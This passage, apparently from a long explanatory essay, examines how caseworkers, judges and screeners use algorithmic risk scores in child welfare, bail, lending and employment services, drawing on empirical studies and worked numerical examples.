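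The weighing is hard to observe because people who detain more defendants after seeing a score may have become more afraid of risk, or may just think the risk is higher. Green and Chen asked a quarter of their participants only to estimate risk and the rest only to make decisions, using the same 300 defendants and 300 loan applicants. Asking everyone for an estimate before each decision would have drawn attention to risk and spoiled the comparison. Half of each group saw the model's prediction. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant to approximate what the deciders believed about that defendant.

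The score made estimates more accurate in both settings, but it also changed how people acted on a given estimate. For a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, participants who saw the score were 6.3 percentage points less likely to choose detention. At an estimated 60%, they were 8.7 points more likely to choose it. In loan decisions, the score made participants more cautious at nearly every level of estimated risk. At an estimated 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection rose from 8.7% without the score to 18.8% with it.

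Green and Chen then used simulations to isolate the effect of the changed weighing. If the score had changed only the estimates, the gap between Black and white detention rates would have been 5.6 percentage points. The changed weighing widened the gap to 7.5 points because it reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 for Black defendants.

In the loans task, the change in weighing reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points. People without the score had overestimated the risk of default, so better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%. Instead, the rejection rate with the score was 23.2%. The 8.3 points therefore mostly reflect a fall in rejections that did not happen, as the rate rose by about one point compared with having no score.

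Inattention could also explain the loans result. Only participants who made estimates could earn a bonus for accuracy, so those who made decisions may have paid less attention to the score. If so, they would have kept rejecting about as many applicants as before, which is what happened, and the analysis would have counted this as extra caution. Inattention explains the bail result less well, because there the deciders did change their decisions.

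Participants did not seem to notice any change in themselves. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. An agency that wants to know whether a tool has changed its officials' priorities probably can't find out by asking them.

### From online workers to officials

Green and Chen give reasons to expect something similar among officials. Judges and financial professionals are subject to many of the same framing effects as other people, and in some studies the financial professionals showed stronger effects. Green and Chen also cite an experiment with 340 judges, in which a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one in simulated sentencing decisions. The experiment could not show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or how they weighed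 risk against other considerations.

The effect may be weaker among caseworkers, who have training, colleagues, a supervisor and a legal standard. Green and Chen's participants finished the whole experiment in about 19 minutes. The theoretical model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) predicts that people with less experience, or less information about a case, depend more on a recommendation. If that is right, experiments with lay people will tend to exaggerate the effect.

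The best field evidence comes from Kentucky, where bail judges already had a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this requirement, the paper estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, probably because it protected judges from blame.

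Public scrutiny can also affect whether officials follow a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

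So real officials can change how they weigh a risk even when the calculated risk stays the same. But both of these studies concern recommendations, while Green and Chen showed people only a prediction. The Kentucky judges also became more lenient rather than more cautious. In the larger Colorado county's trial, access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation. I expect a new tool to affect how officials weigh risk, but I would not use the 1.9 or the 8.3 to predict what will happen in a particular agency.

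### How far to trust the case at hand

Estimating has difficulties of its own. A frightening phone call may describe a dangerous home, or it may come from a caller who misunderstood something. Grimon and Mills use a standard statistical formula to describe how a careful team would allow for this:

E[r|m] = (1 − γ)α + γm

- *r* is the child's true risk of maltreatment, which nobody can observe.
- *m* is the signal from the case, meaning the team's own impression of the risk. It equals r plus a random error.
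- *α* is the average risk in the population.
- *γ* is the reliability of the signal, from 0 to 1. It is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error.
- *E[r|m]* is the best estimate of r for a team that has the signal m.

Suppose the average risk is 5 on an invented scale and the signal from one case is 15. With a reliability of 0.4, the best estimate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9. With a reliability of 0.6, it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11. Both estimates are below 15 because an unusually high signal is often high partly because of error.

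The signal m is the team's impression of the risk, not the algorithm's score. Grimon and Mills assume that the score makes this impression less noisy, for example by preventing mistakes about the family's history or by leaving more time to discuss the new allegation. If true risk has a variance of 6, reducing the error variance from 9 to 4 raises the signal's reliability from 0.4 to 0.6.

In their model, the harm to a child grows with the square of the team's underestimate. Suppose the child's true risk is 13. An estimate of 9 is too low by 4 and produces 16 units of harm, while an estimate of 11 is too low by 2 and produces 4 units. An overestimate does the child no harm in the model, though it may waste an investigator's time. (Families who have been through a needless investigation might disagree.)

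A more reliable signal also weakens the effect of a team's false belief about a group, because the team relies on the belief less, even though it still holds it. Suppose the team thinks that children from some group have an average risk of 8, when the true average is 5. For a child with a signal of 5, the team's estimate is 6.8 at a reliability of 0.4 and 6.2 at 0.6. Without the false belief, the estimate would be 5 in both cases.

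All of this depends on the score reducing error. A score built on a wrongly matched file could increase it. The formula also depends on the team giving each piece of information its proper weight, which is especially hard when the same information arrives by two routes.

### Counting the same history twice

Grimon and Mills report that caseworkers could look up nearly all the information the Colorado tool used. A team worried by six earlier reports on a family may then take a score of 19 as confirmation, even though the score may be 19 because of those six reports.

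Odds make the size of the mistake clear. Suppose a child's odds of entering foster care are 1 to 24, a risk of 4%, before anyone looks at the family's history. The history multiplies those odds by 4.

| What the team counts | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1 to 24 | 4% |
| The history, once | 4 to 24 | 14% |
| The history, then again through the score | 16 to 24 | 40% |

The file and the score contain the same evidence, so multiplying the odds once for each counts that evidence twice. Multiplying twice would be correct if the two were independent. The Colorado models don't use the new allegation, so the team can adjust the score for it. If the allegation doubles the odds, the team should raise its estimate from 14% to 25%. A team that has already counted the history twice will raise its estimate from 40% to 57%.

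In a screening meeting, a remark such as "there's a long history, and the score is high too" can have the same effect as multiplying odds, even though nobody does the calculation aloud.

Professional experience does not prevent the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their assessments. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

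These errors can partly cancel out. In the example above, a team that half-trusts the score might multiply the odds by 2 instead of 4 when it counts the history again. Its estimate would be 25%, which is still above the correct 14% but much closer to it than 40% is. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that distrust can compensate for double counting, and that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of a person who double counts. A manager who tells staff to trust the tool more, without explaining what information it uses, could make their estimates worse.

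The harm from double counting depends on how much of the tool's information the official already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who ignore this overlap entirely. When the overlap is small, the tool still improves their decisions. When it is moderate, only a strong tool helps, and a weak one makes their decisions worse. When it is large, combining the person's judgment with the tool's is never the best choice, so one or the other should decide alone.

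Much of what the Colorado tools' scores summarise may be new to the team, even though the overlap looks large on paper, because a team with a few minutes for each family can't absorb hundreds of data fields. Swedish caseworkers can see a jobseeker's age and education, but probably don't know the median income in their postcode area. Neither theoretical paper measured the overlap in a public agency. The better results in the Colorado trial suggest that double counting did not cancel the tool's benefits there.

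A team can reduce the danger by treating the score as a summary of the history and asking what else its members know. The team should still read the file, which may show that the score is based on a mistake. If the file contains only information already used in the score, the team should leave its estimate unchanged.

### The person at highest risk may not gain the most

Suppose the estimate is exactly right. It still describes what will probably happen if the agency does nothing, and the agency also needs to know what its help would change. Imai and colleagues illustrate the difference with cash bail, which requires defendants to put up money for their release. They divide defendants into four groups:

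- Some would not be rearrested with or without cash bail.
- Some would be rearrested only without it, so cash bail prevents a crime.
- Some would be rearrested only with it, so cash bail backfires.
- Some would be rearrested either way.

A risk score measures the chance of rearrest without cash bail. It is therefore high both for people whose rearrest cash bail would prevent and for people who would be rearrested either way. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that accounts for what would happen under each decision, though they have not built one for courts to use.

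The same problem arises with training places. Rambjer describes an employment service that wants to help the people most likely to stay unemployed and also wants to get as many people as possible into work. The value of giving someone a place is:

α(1 − y0) + (1 − α)γ

The letters α and γ have new meanings in this formula. Here α is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the service puts on need, and γ is the treatment effect, the amount by which the programme raises the person's chance of work. The term y0 is the chance of work without the programme, so 1 − y0 is the risk of unemployment.

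Consider two invented jobseekers and one place:

| | Chance of work without the programme | Chance with it | Need (1 − y0) | Benefit (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The value of giving the place to A is 0.80α + 0.05(1 − α), and for B it is 0.50α + 0.20(1 − α). The two are equal when α, the weight on need, is one third. A should get the place if α is higher, and B should if it is lower. A tool that ranks people by their chance of work without help will always put A first. That may be the right choice, but ten places for people like A would produce half an extra job on average, while ten for people like B would produce two.

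Rambjer proves that ranking by risk is best at every level of capacity only if the benefit of the programme falls steadily as a person's prospects improve. Detention before trial comes close to meeting the equivalent condition. Someone in a cell can't miss a hearing or commit a crime outside, so detaining the riskiest people prevents the most misconduct. The effects of job programmes are less predictable. Studies generally find larger effects for people with worse prospects, but they compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk. A caseworker can't use those averages to tell which of two similar jobseekers will gain more from a welding course.

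Predicting how much a person would benefit from a course, rather than their risk, requires a randomised experiment or very detailed records, because nobody can observe the same person both taking the course and not taking it. Records from an employment service are a poor substitute for an experiment because caseworkers choose who gets help, partly for reasons they don't write down.

This leaves a role for the caseworker, who may learn in conversation that A has a health problem that the course won't address, or that B needs only a certificate to get hired. (On average, Swedish caseworkers did not improve on the tool's choices when they departed from them.) But the caseworker can't work out from any record how much weight to give need. In Sweden, the government conveys its priorities through general goals and steering documents. If it never says how much extra employment it would give up to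 help those worst off, each caseworker has to guess, and people with the same prospects may get different decisions.

To include fairness in the same calculation, Rambjer adds a penalty when the last person given a place from one group has a lower value, combining need and benefit, than the last person from another. If the last native jobseeker given a place has a value of 0.40 and the last immigrant a value of 0.30, the service is applying a stricter standard to natives. Comparing only the share of each group that gets help would not reveal this, because the groups may differ in their prospects.

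### The same score when places run short

An agency needs to rank people only when it lacks room for everyone. In Rambjer's model, the service can afford programmes for only a fixed share of jobseekers, so it sets the cutoff to fill exactly that many places. With equal weight on need and benefit, A's value is 0.425 and B's is 0.35. If the budget allows a cutoff of 0.30, both get a place. If budget cuts raise the cutoff to 0.40, B no longer gets one, even though B's prospects and likely benefit have not changed.

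If the larger Colorado county went by the score alone, its present staff could visit the children in roughly bands 15 to 20. With a third fewer investigators, it could reach only bands 17 to 20. A child with a score of 15 would still have a 14% chance of placement, but investigators would visit higher-scoring children instead. A needless investigation would then carry more weight in the cost rule, because it would take the place of a more urgent one.

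Broad bands make the change more abrupt. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model an agency that serves the highest category first, then the next, and allocates the remaining places at random within the category where they run out. If 20 people are labelled "very high" and 30 are labelled "high", 50 places are enough for everyone. With 35 places, each person in the "high" category has a one-in-two chance, and with 20, none of them gets a place.

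Scarcity can also widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages differ by half a standard deviation. A cutoff at the higher group's average selects 50% of that group and 31% of the other, a ratio of 1.6. Raising the cutoff by one and a half standard deviations leaves 6.7% and 2.3%, a ratio of 2.9. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, show that more accurate scores strengthen this effect, because random errors in a poor ranking let in some people from the lower-scoring group. They found the same pattern in records of 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and in American breast cancer data, where they lowered accuracy by adding random noise to existing scores.

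A wider gap can be fair if one group needs more help, because an accurate ranking should then give that group more. The result matters most where the score reflects something other than need, or where selection brings a burden such as an investigation. In either case, an agency that checked its tool for disparities before a budget cut should check again afterward.

Limited capacity can justify not visiting a family with a score of 15, but it doesn't lower the family's risk or cancel a legal duty to investigate.

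## How officials discuss a score in a real case

Soon after Douglas County introduced its tool in early 2019, it filmed 52 of its screening meetings for a group of researchers. Eleven recordings failed to save, so Eiermann and colleagues worked from word-for-word transcripts of the other 41, which cover 207 reports. The county chose at random which teams could open the score, so only some of the discussions include a score.

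### Twelve minutes for each report

A Douglas team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the members change daily and come from a pool of about 40 staff. Two or three teams meet each morning to work through the previous day's reports.

The team first looked up the family's earlier child protection reports and the parents' court records, which took 3.1 minutes on average in the transcripts. Reading the new report took 4.5 minutes, and the first discussion took 2.8. A team with access to the score opened it only after these steps, and was supposed to consider it before making a final decision. The average report took 12.15 minutes, which left less than two minutes for the score and everything else.

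Teams dealt with a few clear cases in under five minutes. In these, the family had no history, and the allegation concerned only the past or fell well short of the legal threshold. Most reports were less clear. Callers left out important facts or didn't know them. Divorcing parents accused each other, and nobody could tell whom to believe. Some families had such long records that it was hard to see which parts mattered for the new allegation. Even when the facts were clear, staff had wide discretion to decide whether a family's troubles were serious enough to investigate.

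Teams spent about ten minutes piecing together their own account of the family before they saw the score. What they did with the score depended largely on whether it fitted that account.

### Scores that fitted, and scores in the middle

When the score matched the team's judgment, the team said so and went on to the next report. Caseworkers remarked that a low score "sounds about right" after they had decided to close a case. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's judgment.

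Teams gave little attention to scores near the middle of the scale. The teams that got an 8 and a 12 puzzled over them, and one caseworker called such scores "useless". A team can't postpone its decision, but the county had set no cutoff, and no team in the transcripts chose its own from the placement rates on the chart. If teams disregard scores from 6 to 15, they disregard ten of the twenty bands, which hold half of the region's child reports.

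### Explaining a score away

Teams discussed the score longest when it surprised them. Some made a game of guessing it before they looked. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8, but the score was 15. After hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", the caseworker stuck with 8. The caseworker may have been joking, but teams often responded to surprising scores in the same way, by looking for a fault in the tool rather than reconsidering their own assessment.

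Staff often complained that the score depended too much on history. A team discussing a child hurt in an altercation with their mother wanted an investigation whatever the score. A caseworker guessed that the score "would be a 1" without the earlier records, because the injury didn't count toward it. Another team closed a case with a score of 19, reasoning that the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them.

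Caseworkers also suspected that single facts, especially alcohol, allegations of sexual abuse and the presence of young children, had too much influence on the score. They gave little weight to a parent's drinking unless it endangered the child, for example when a child said a parent had driven her while drunk. In one case the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team thought the tool had missed this and scored the family too high.

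The third complaint was that the tool lacked context. Staff drew on several kinds of knowledge that it did not have:

- *The source.* They trusted health workers and police officers more than young children or adults in a divorce.
- *Other help.* They knew which families could get therapy, counselling or drug treatment without child protection.
- *Combinations.* They looked at how circumstances interacted, such as drug use by a mother who was breastfeeding.
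- *Custody.* They worked out which parent, partner or grandparent the child was actually staying with.
- *Ordinary behaviour.* They had a sense of what to expect from a child of a given age, or from a parent under a given strain.

What staff knew about a family could affect how they judged a score or whether they closed a report. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, when the new report concerned a step-parent. In four cases, staff closed a report because the family already had a social worker or a parent was already seeing a drug counsellor. State rules let them deal with new concerns within an assessment already open.

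Other explanations were weaker. One caseworker attributed a low score to the family's sparse history, which contained only a drink-driving charge. The Douglas model doesn't use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score. The caseworker was right, though, that the score could not have reflected the family's more recent troubles. Nobody in the room knew how much weight the model gave to alcohol.

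The objection that a family's problems are old is a poor criticism of the forecast, but it may be a good reason not to investigate. Vaithianathan and colleagues list inputs that count earlier reports and allegations separately for the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, so the model could distinguish old trouble from new. Grimon and Mills report that in the larger Colorado county, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another visit may achieve little for such a family. The Douglas teams rarely separated "this score is too high", which is a claim about the tool, from "this score is right, but a visit won't help", since both end in a closed case.

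### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In the first, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. The child had lacerations that might have come from scratching, and the score was 16. A caseworker then urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously because nobody had been able to rule out abuse, and the team reversed its decision.

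The score contained no information about the lacerations, but it could still make them matter more to the decision. As an invented example, suppose that an unexplained injury triples the odds of serious harm. It would raise the risk to about 9% for a child whose history suggests 3%, and to about 38% for a child whose history suggests 17%. A team that investigates above 10% would close the first case and investigate the second, even though the evidence about the injury is the same.

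The second case was an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had meant to close the report because another report about the child was already open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable closing it and said somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation of both.

Both changes were towards investigating. No team in the transcripts dropped a planned investigation because of a low score. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a case "because of the score". They had some reason to expect this, since the county planned for two managers to share the reviews of cases that teams wanted to close despite a high score.

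Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether decisions followed the score across the reports. In a logistic regression, the coefficient on the score was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is indistinguishable from no effect. But the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval is consistent with anything from a drop in the odds to about a sixth to a tripling as the score rises from 1 to 20.

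The researchers took the result to confirm that scores seldom changed decisions. The quotations are better evidence for that than the regression. Even if a team never changed its mind because of a score, its decisions could still be strongly associated with the scores if it also based its judgement on the family's history. The lack of an association mainly shows that teams decided on other grounds, which could be good or bad.

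The transcripts come from one wealthy county in the first months of a new tool. Since then the county has updated the tool, moved its meetings online during the pandemic and cut its overall rate of investigation. The staff knew they were being filmed, and one remarked on it. But they did not know what the researchers were looking for, and they chatted freely about their private lives, so the researchers doubt that people censored themselves much. The passage of time may matter more than the cameras. In the third county, Haim and Vaithianathan found that staff consulted the tool more often as the months passed, while its effect on decisions weakened. They could not tell whether staff had learned from the tool or had begun to disregard it.

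### What practitioners say they do

Interviews give a more favourable picture. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) reports interviews of about an hour each with 13 practitioners in children's services. They worked at four sites and used three tools, one American and two British. Snow asked how they used the tool and had them talk through three invented cases.

Her term "artificing" is a play on "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a good-enough decision when time and information are short. It means combining a tool's output with one's own judgement. Snow put people in this group if they were willing to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool, and nine of the 13 qualified. Five showed *algorithm aversion*, meaning that they ignored the tool or gave it no real influence. One showed signs of *automation bias*, or deferring to it. (Two people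 fell into two groups each.)

Several of the nine said the tool gave them a reason to look at a case again. One said that if she had decided not to respond to a case and then saw a score of 20, she would review it and ask whether she was still comfortable with her decision, though she might not change her mind. She also said she could be tempted to close a report out of habit when the same family kept coming back, and the tool reminded her to ask whether she was biased. Another said that people who have long worked in social work build up a tolerance for neglect, which a tool can help counteract. Others used their tool to decide which children to discuss first, or treated it like advice from an experienced colleague.

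Snow found that seven of the nine also showed bias. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but the week before, the service had wrongly closed an almost identical case of a child who was being abused. Several people said they would now be more cautious, which Snow classed as recall bias, the tendency to give too much weight to an example that comes easily to mind. Others treated the boy as high risk because they already believed that poor attendance was a bad sign. The figure of seven depends on how Snow read these answers. One missed case of abuse is evidence, though weak, that the tool can be wrong about such children, and Snow accepts that she can't rule out that people were reasonably learning from it.

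Five conditions accompanied the combined use of tool and judgement, and their opposites tended to accompany aversion:

| Condition | People who combined the two | People who ignored the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many of its data sources | Knew little about its data or workings |
| View of human judgement | Saw its limits and biases | Thought it superior |
| Value of the tool | Thought it helped them do a better job | Thought they would hardly miss it |
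| Chance to modify it | Could often suggest improvements | Felt that nobody listened |
| Fit with expectations | Usually found that it agreed with them | Had seen results that made no sense to them |

The table covers 13 people, so it can only suggest what to look for. The conditions may be results of liking a tool as much as causes, since people who like a tool have more reason to learn about it. Snow thinks the last condition is a bad reason to trust a tool. A practitioner who values a tool because it agrees with her has learned little from it, and the same seems largely true of the Douglas teams, who readily accepted scores that matched their own judgment.

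Part of the gap between the two findings arises because Snow counted people who were willing to reconsider (nine out of 13), whereas Eiermann and colleagues counted decisions that changed (two). A person can look again at a case, find nothing new and keep the same decision, which the practitioner who spoke of a score of 20 expected to happen fairly often. A transcript would also not show second thoughts that a person kept to themselves. But two of Snow's four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so some of her interviewees were predicting their own behaviour.

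Such predictions can be too optimistic, as in Douglas County. About three months before the launch, its staff held mock meetings in which they made a decision on a recent report, saw the score and discussed whether to change their minds. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a strong consensus that the scores helped people consider a family's history and think more critically. In the filmed meetings, however, a caseworker who was surprised by a score said that for the most part it didn't change what she thought. The mock meetings used selected cases, in some of which the score clashed with the original decision, and staff then learned what had happened to the family. A real team doesn't find that out in the meeting, so it has much less reason to doubt its judgment.

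The interviews and the transcripts both suggest that high scores lead officials to intervene more than low scores lead them to close cases. One of Snow's interviewees said she would never cancel an investigation because of a low score. The one interviewee who deferred to the tool did so in a hypothetical case, where it raised five warnings about a child even though she had met the child and seen nothing wrong. Snow suspects this was more from caution than from faith in the tool, and found nobody who would close a case against their own judgement because the tool rated it low.

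### Good judgement or rationalisation

The Douglas transcripts fit two explanations. The teams may have been right to discount a score that contained nothing about the allegation they were considering, or they may have already made up their minds and been looking for reasons not to change them.

Haim and Vaithianathan think discretion is most valuable when the new report changes the team's understanding of the family, and that otherwise a team would do better to rely on the score. This rule clearly supports using discretion for the child hurt in the altercation and for the report about the step-parent, but not for the family with a score of 19 and only old problems, unless the team had concluded that another visit would be useless.

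The best sign of rationalisation is that officials criticised the score only when they disagreed with it. When a score of 1 struck one team as too low, its members pointed out that the family probably had no history. The score doesn't take the new allegation into account, so a low score that supports closing a case has the same weakness, but nobody mentioned it in those cases. One innocent explanation is that a busy team has little reason to examine a score that wouldn't change its decision. Even so, the team shouldn't become more confident because of a score that matches its view.

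Later outcomes could show whether the teams used information that the tool lacked. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose a test that pairs cases with very similar data. Suppose two children have nearly identical records, and a team investigates one and closes the other. If the team is only guessing between them, the swapped decisions should fit later outcomes just as well on average. If the real decisions fit those outcomes better than almost all versions with pairs swapped at random, the team must have used information that was not in the records.

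For instance, if one child in each of 20 such pairs later came to harm and the other did not, a team that was guessing would pick the right child in about ten pairs. It would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. So even if a tool predicted better than a Douglas team, the team might still have something to add.

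Child protection is harder to test, because an investigation can prevent the harm that would have shown the team was right. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) deals with a similar problem among college advisers, whose help may change the grades a researcher would use to judge their choice of students. It tests whether the advisers' actions are related to students' results after accounting for the algorithm's information. The paper treats such a relationship as necessary but not sufficient to prove expertise, so it also uses qualitative evidence.

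Grimon and Mills avoided the problem by studying children whose cases the teams closed. Since nobody investigated these children after the report, a difference in later harm between teams with and without the tool should reflect which cases they chose to close. When teams had the tool, these children scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment. The estimate is only marginally significant, but other checks supported it. Yet teams investigated children with high and low scores at nearly the same rate, with or without the tool. The teams with the tool apparently chose better without following the score, so the flat result in Douglas does not show that teams there gained nothing from their scores.

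Notes from those meetings suggest how this might happen. When the tool was available, the share of discussions that included words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", was 4.3 percentage points higher. Mentions of siblings and custody rose by 4.1 points, which may mean that teams paid closer attention to every child on a report, but this result is less certain. Word counts are a crude measure of attention, but they fit the idea that the score prompted teams to ask what had changed in a family. However, those teams saw the score first, so the result may not apply to Douglas, where the trial was too small to measure later harm.

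Even good outcomes would not rule out rationalisation, because a team can be right the first time and still invent a bad reason for dismissing the score. To detect this, researchers could give several teams the same old report and show some of them a score of 3 and others a 19. Before opening the score, each team would write down how much it expected to learn from it and what number would make it reconsider. A team with a sound objection to the tool should raise it then. If a team objects only after seeing an unwelcome number, and teams shown the other number never raise the same objection, the team that objected is probably defending its earlier decision. The county's mock meetings already used old reports and asked for a decision before the score, so this test would need few changes to them and would put no family at risk.

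## What an official must know to use a score

An official needs to know something about how the agency arrives at a score to have a good reason for relying on it or objecting to it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a call screener in Allegheny County who asked a visiting researcher how the county's child-protection tool worked. The county had been using the tool for about five years. The researchers visited the screening office twice in two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and two of the supervisors make 14 decisions. The sample is small and comes from one office, but the researchers could check what staff believed about the tool against its published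 description.

Reading a score well takes four kinds of knowledge:

| Knowledge of | A mistake made without it |
|---|---|
| The tool: what it predicts, and from which data | Reading a two-year forecast of foster care as a measure of danger today |
| The numbers: base rates, bands and uncertainty | Telling everyone flagged as high risk to expect the bad outcome, when most will avoid it |
| The field: which facts matter, and whose word to trust | Counting six calls from one angry ex-husband as six signs of danger |
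| The law and the services: which decisions are possible | Recommending a residential place that does not exist |

### The tool

Most of the Allegheny staff knew little about which data the tool used. They had correctly worked out, for example, that earlier reports and younger children raise the score. They also thought that more people on a report meant a higher score, which is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lower it. Several believed that public benefits counted, although the county had removed those records from the model in November 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then reran the score on a report with new allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse, and it went up. Allegheny's tool has included the broad type of allegation since 2018, unlike the Colorado tools.

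Screeners' beliefs about what the score includes affect their decisions. A screener who thinks it leaves out the allegation will adjust for it, and so count part of it twice. One screener who knew that allegations affected the score was wary of entering too many in case they raised it unfairly, and this caution changes the data used to calculate the score.

The county had deliberately kept staff uninformed because the designers feared that people who knew the inputs would manipulate them to get the score they wanted. That can happen, but some staff experimented despite the secrecy, running the score with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Anyone outside the office could also read the model's documentation on the web.

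### The numbers

Staff can know what a tool predicts and still misread how likely the outcome is. Denmark's employment agency gives caseworkers a prediction of whether a newly unemployed person will stay out of work for a long time. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, found that caseworkers struggled to understand this prediction. They held a workshop for 35 to 40 caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres, then interviewed four caseworkers and a manager, checked their findings with others by telephone, and observed work in a job centre for nine hours.

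An invented example shows why such a prediction is hard to use. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new jobseekers will be unemployed for a long time. A tool flags 15 of those 20, but also 24 of the other 80. Only 15 of the 39 people it flags, or 38%, will be unemployed for a long time, so a caseworker who tells each of them to expect it will be wrong more often than right. The flag is still useful, because only 5 of the 61 people it doesn't flag, or 8%, will be unemployed that long.

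Practice with a tool does not necessarily teach officials what its scores mean. Allegheny's screeners used to bet on the score before they opened it, and their guesses were often accurate. They had learned to predict the tool's scores, but to learn what a 14 means for a family, they would have had to see how many children with that score later went into care.

Uncertainty in the scores also confused them. One supervisor ran the same report several times and saw the score move from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Someone who understands score bands would expect a trivial correction to turn a 14 into a 13 occasionally. But a fall to 7 is a reason to report a fault and to rely on neither score until someone explains the change.

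### The field

Allegheny's staff understood the families better. They knew that parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and that each report can raise the score. In one case they overrode a high score because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they investigated despite a low score because the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative whom the tool had not counted. Their reasons sound good, but Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so the results are unknown.

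Officials also need to know the field to interpret the ratings that caseworkers enter. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compares two records that caseworkers in Washington State made of the same families, across 2,000 cases. One was the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which they rated risks from 0 to 5. The other was their written notes, which researchers on an earlier project had converted into ratings.

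The notes and the form often didn't match. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form showed no risk in 31.5% of cases. When they described a lack of basic resources, the form showed no risk in 22.6%. Conversely, 45% of children whose notes indicated no risk from being unable to protect themselves had a rating of moderate or higher on the form.

These are not error rates for the form, since the caseworker produced both records and either could be wrong, or both could be right. A caseworker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but write in the notes that the child is now safe because the mother has acted to protect her. An official who sees only the rating would not know that the caseworker considers the child safe.

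The parents' cooperation with the agency had the highest odds ratio of the items that predicted the form's overall risk rating. A mother may refuse to cooperate because she has something to hide, or because a previous caseworker treated her badly. An experienced reader would look for the reason in the notes before treating the rating as evidence of danger.

### The law and the services

A Danish jobseeker's legal status determines much of what a caseworker can do. Someone registered as "job-ready" has to meet demands such as sending two applications a week, but sick leave suspends these demands. Depression or arthritis can justify the suspension, but cannabis abuse alone cannot. A caseworker told Flügge and colleagues about a woman who had used cannabis for years and was about to start treatment. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave anyway and proposed a joint meeting with her rehabilitation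 counsellor. Even with a perfect forecast of the woman's unemployment, the caseworker would still have needed to know how much leeway the rules allowed.

Decisions can also look simpler in a hypothetical case than they are in practice. At the workshop, 9 of 23 caseworkers voted that an algorithm could decide by itself whether to request a jobseeker's medical records, and the other 14 would have let it advise. In interviews, caseworkers explained that a jobseeker may take the request as a sign of distrust, so asking too early can spoil the relationship. The interviews are probably the better guide, because the votes concerned an imagined tool and an invented jobseeker.

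Sometimes the recommended service does not exist. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year study of a private agency that provides child welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. The study draws on 80 team meetings that Saxena observed and 20 interviews with staff. The agency has to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) questionnaire, whose designers meant its 104 items to help people talk about a child's needs. The state also uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster home and set the foster parents' pay.

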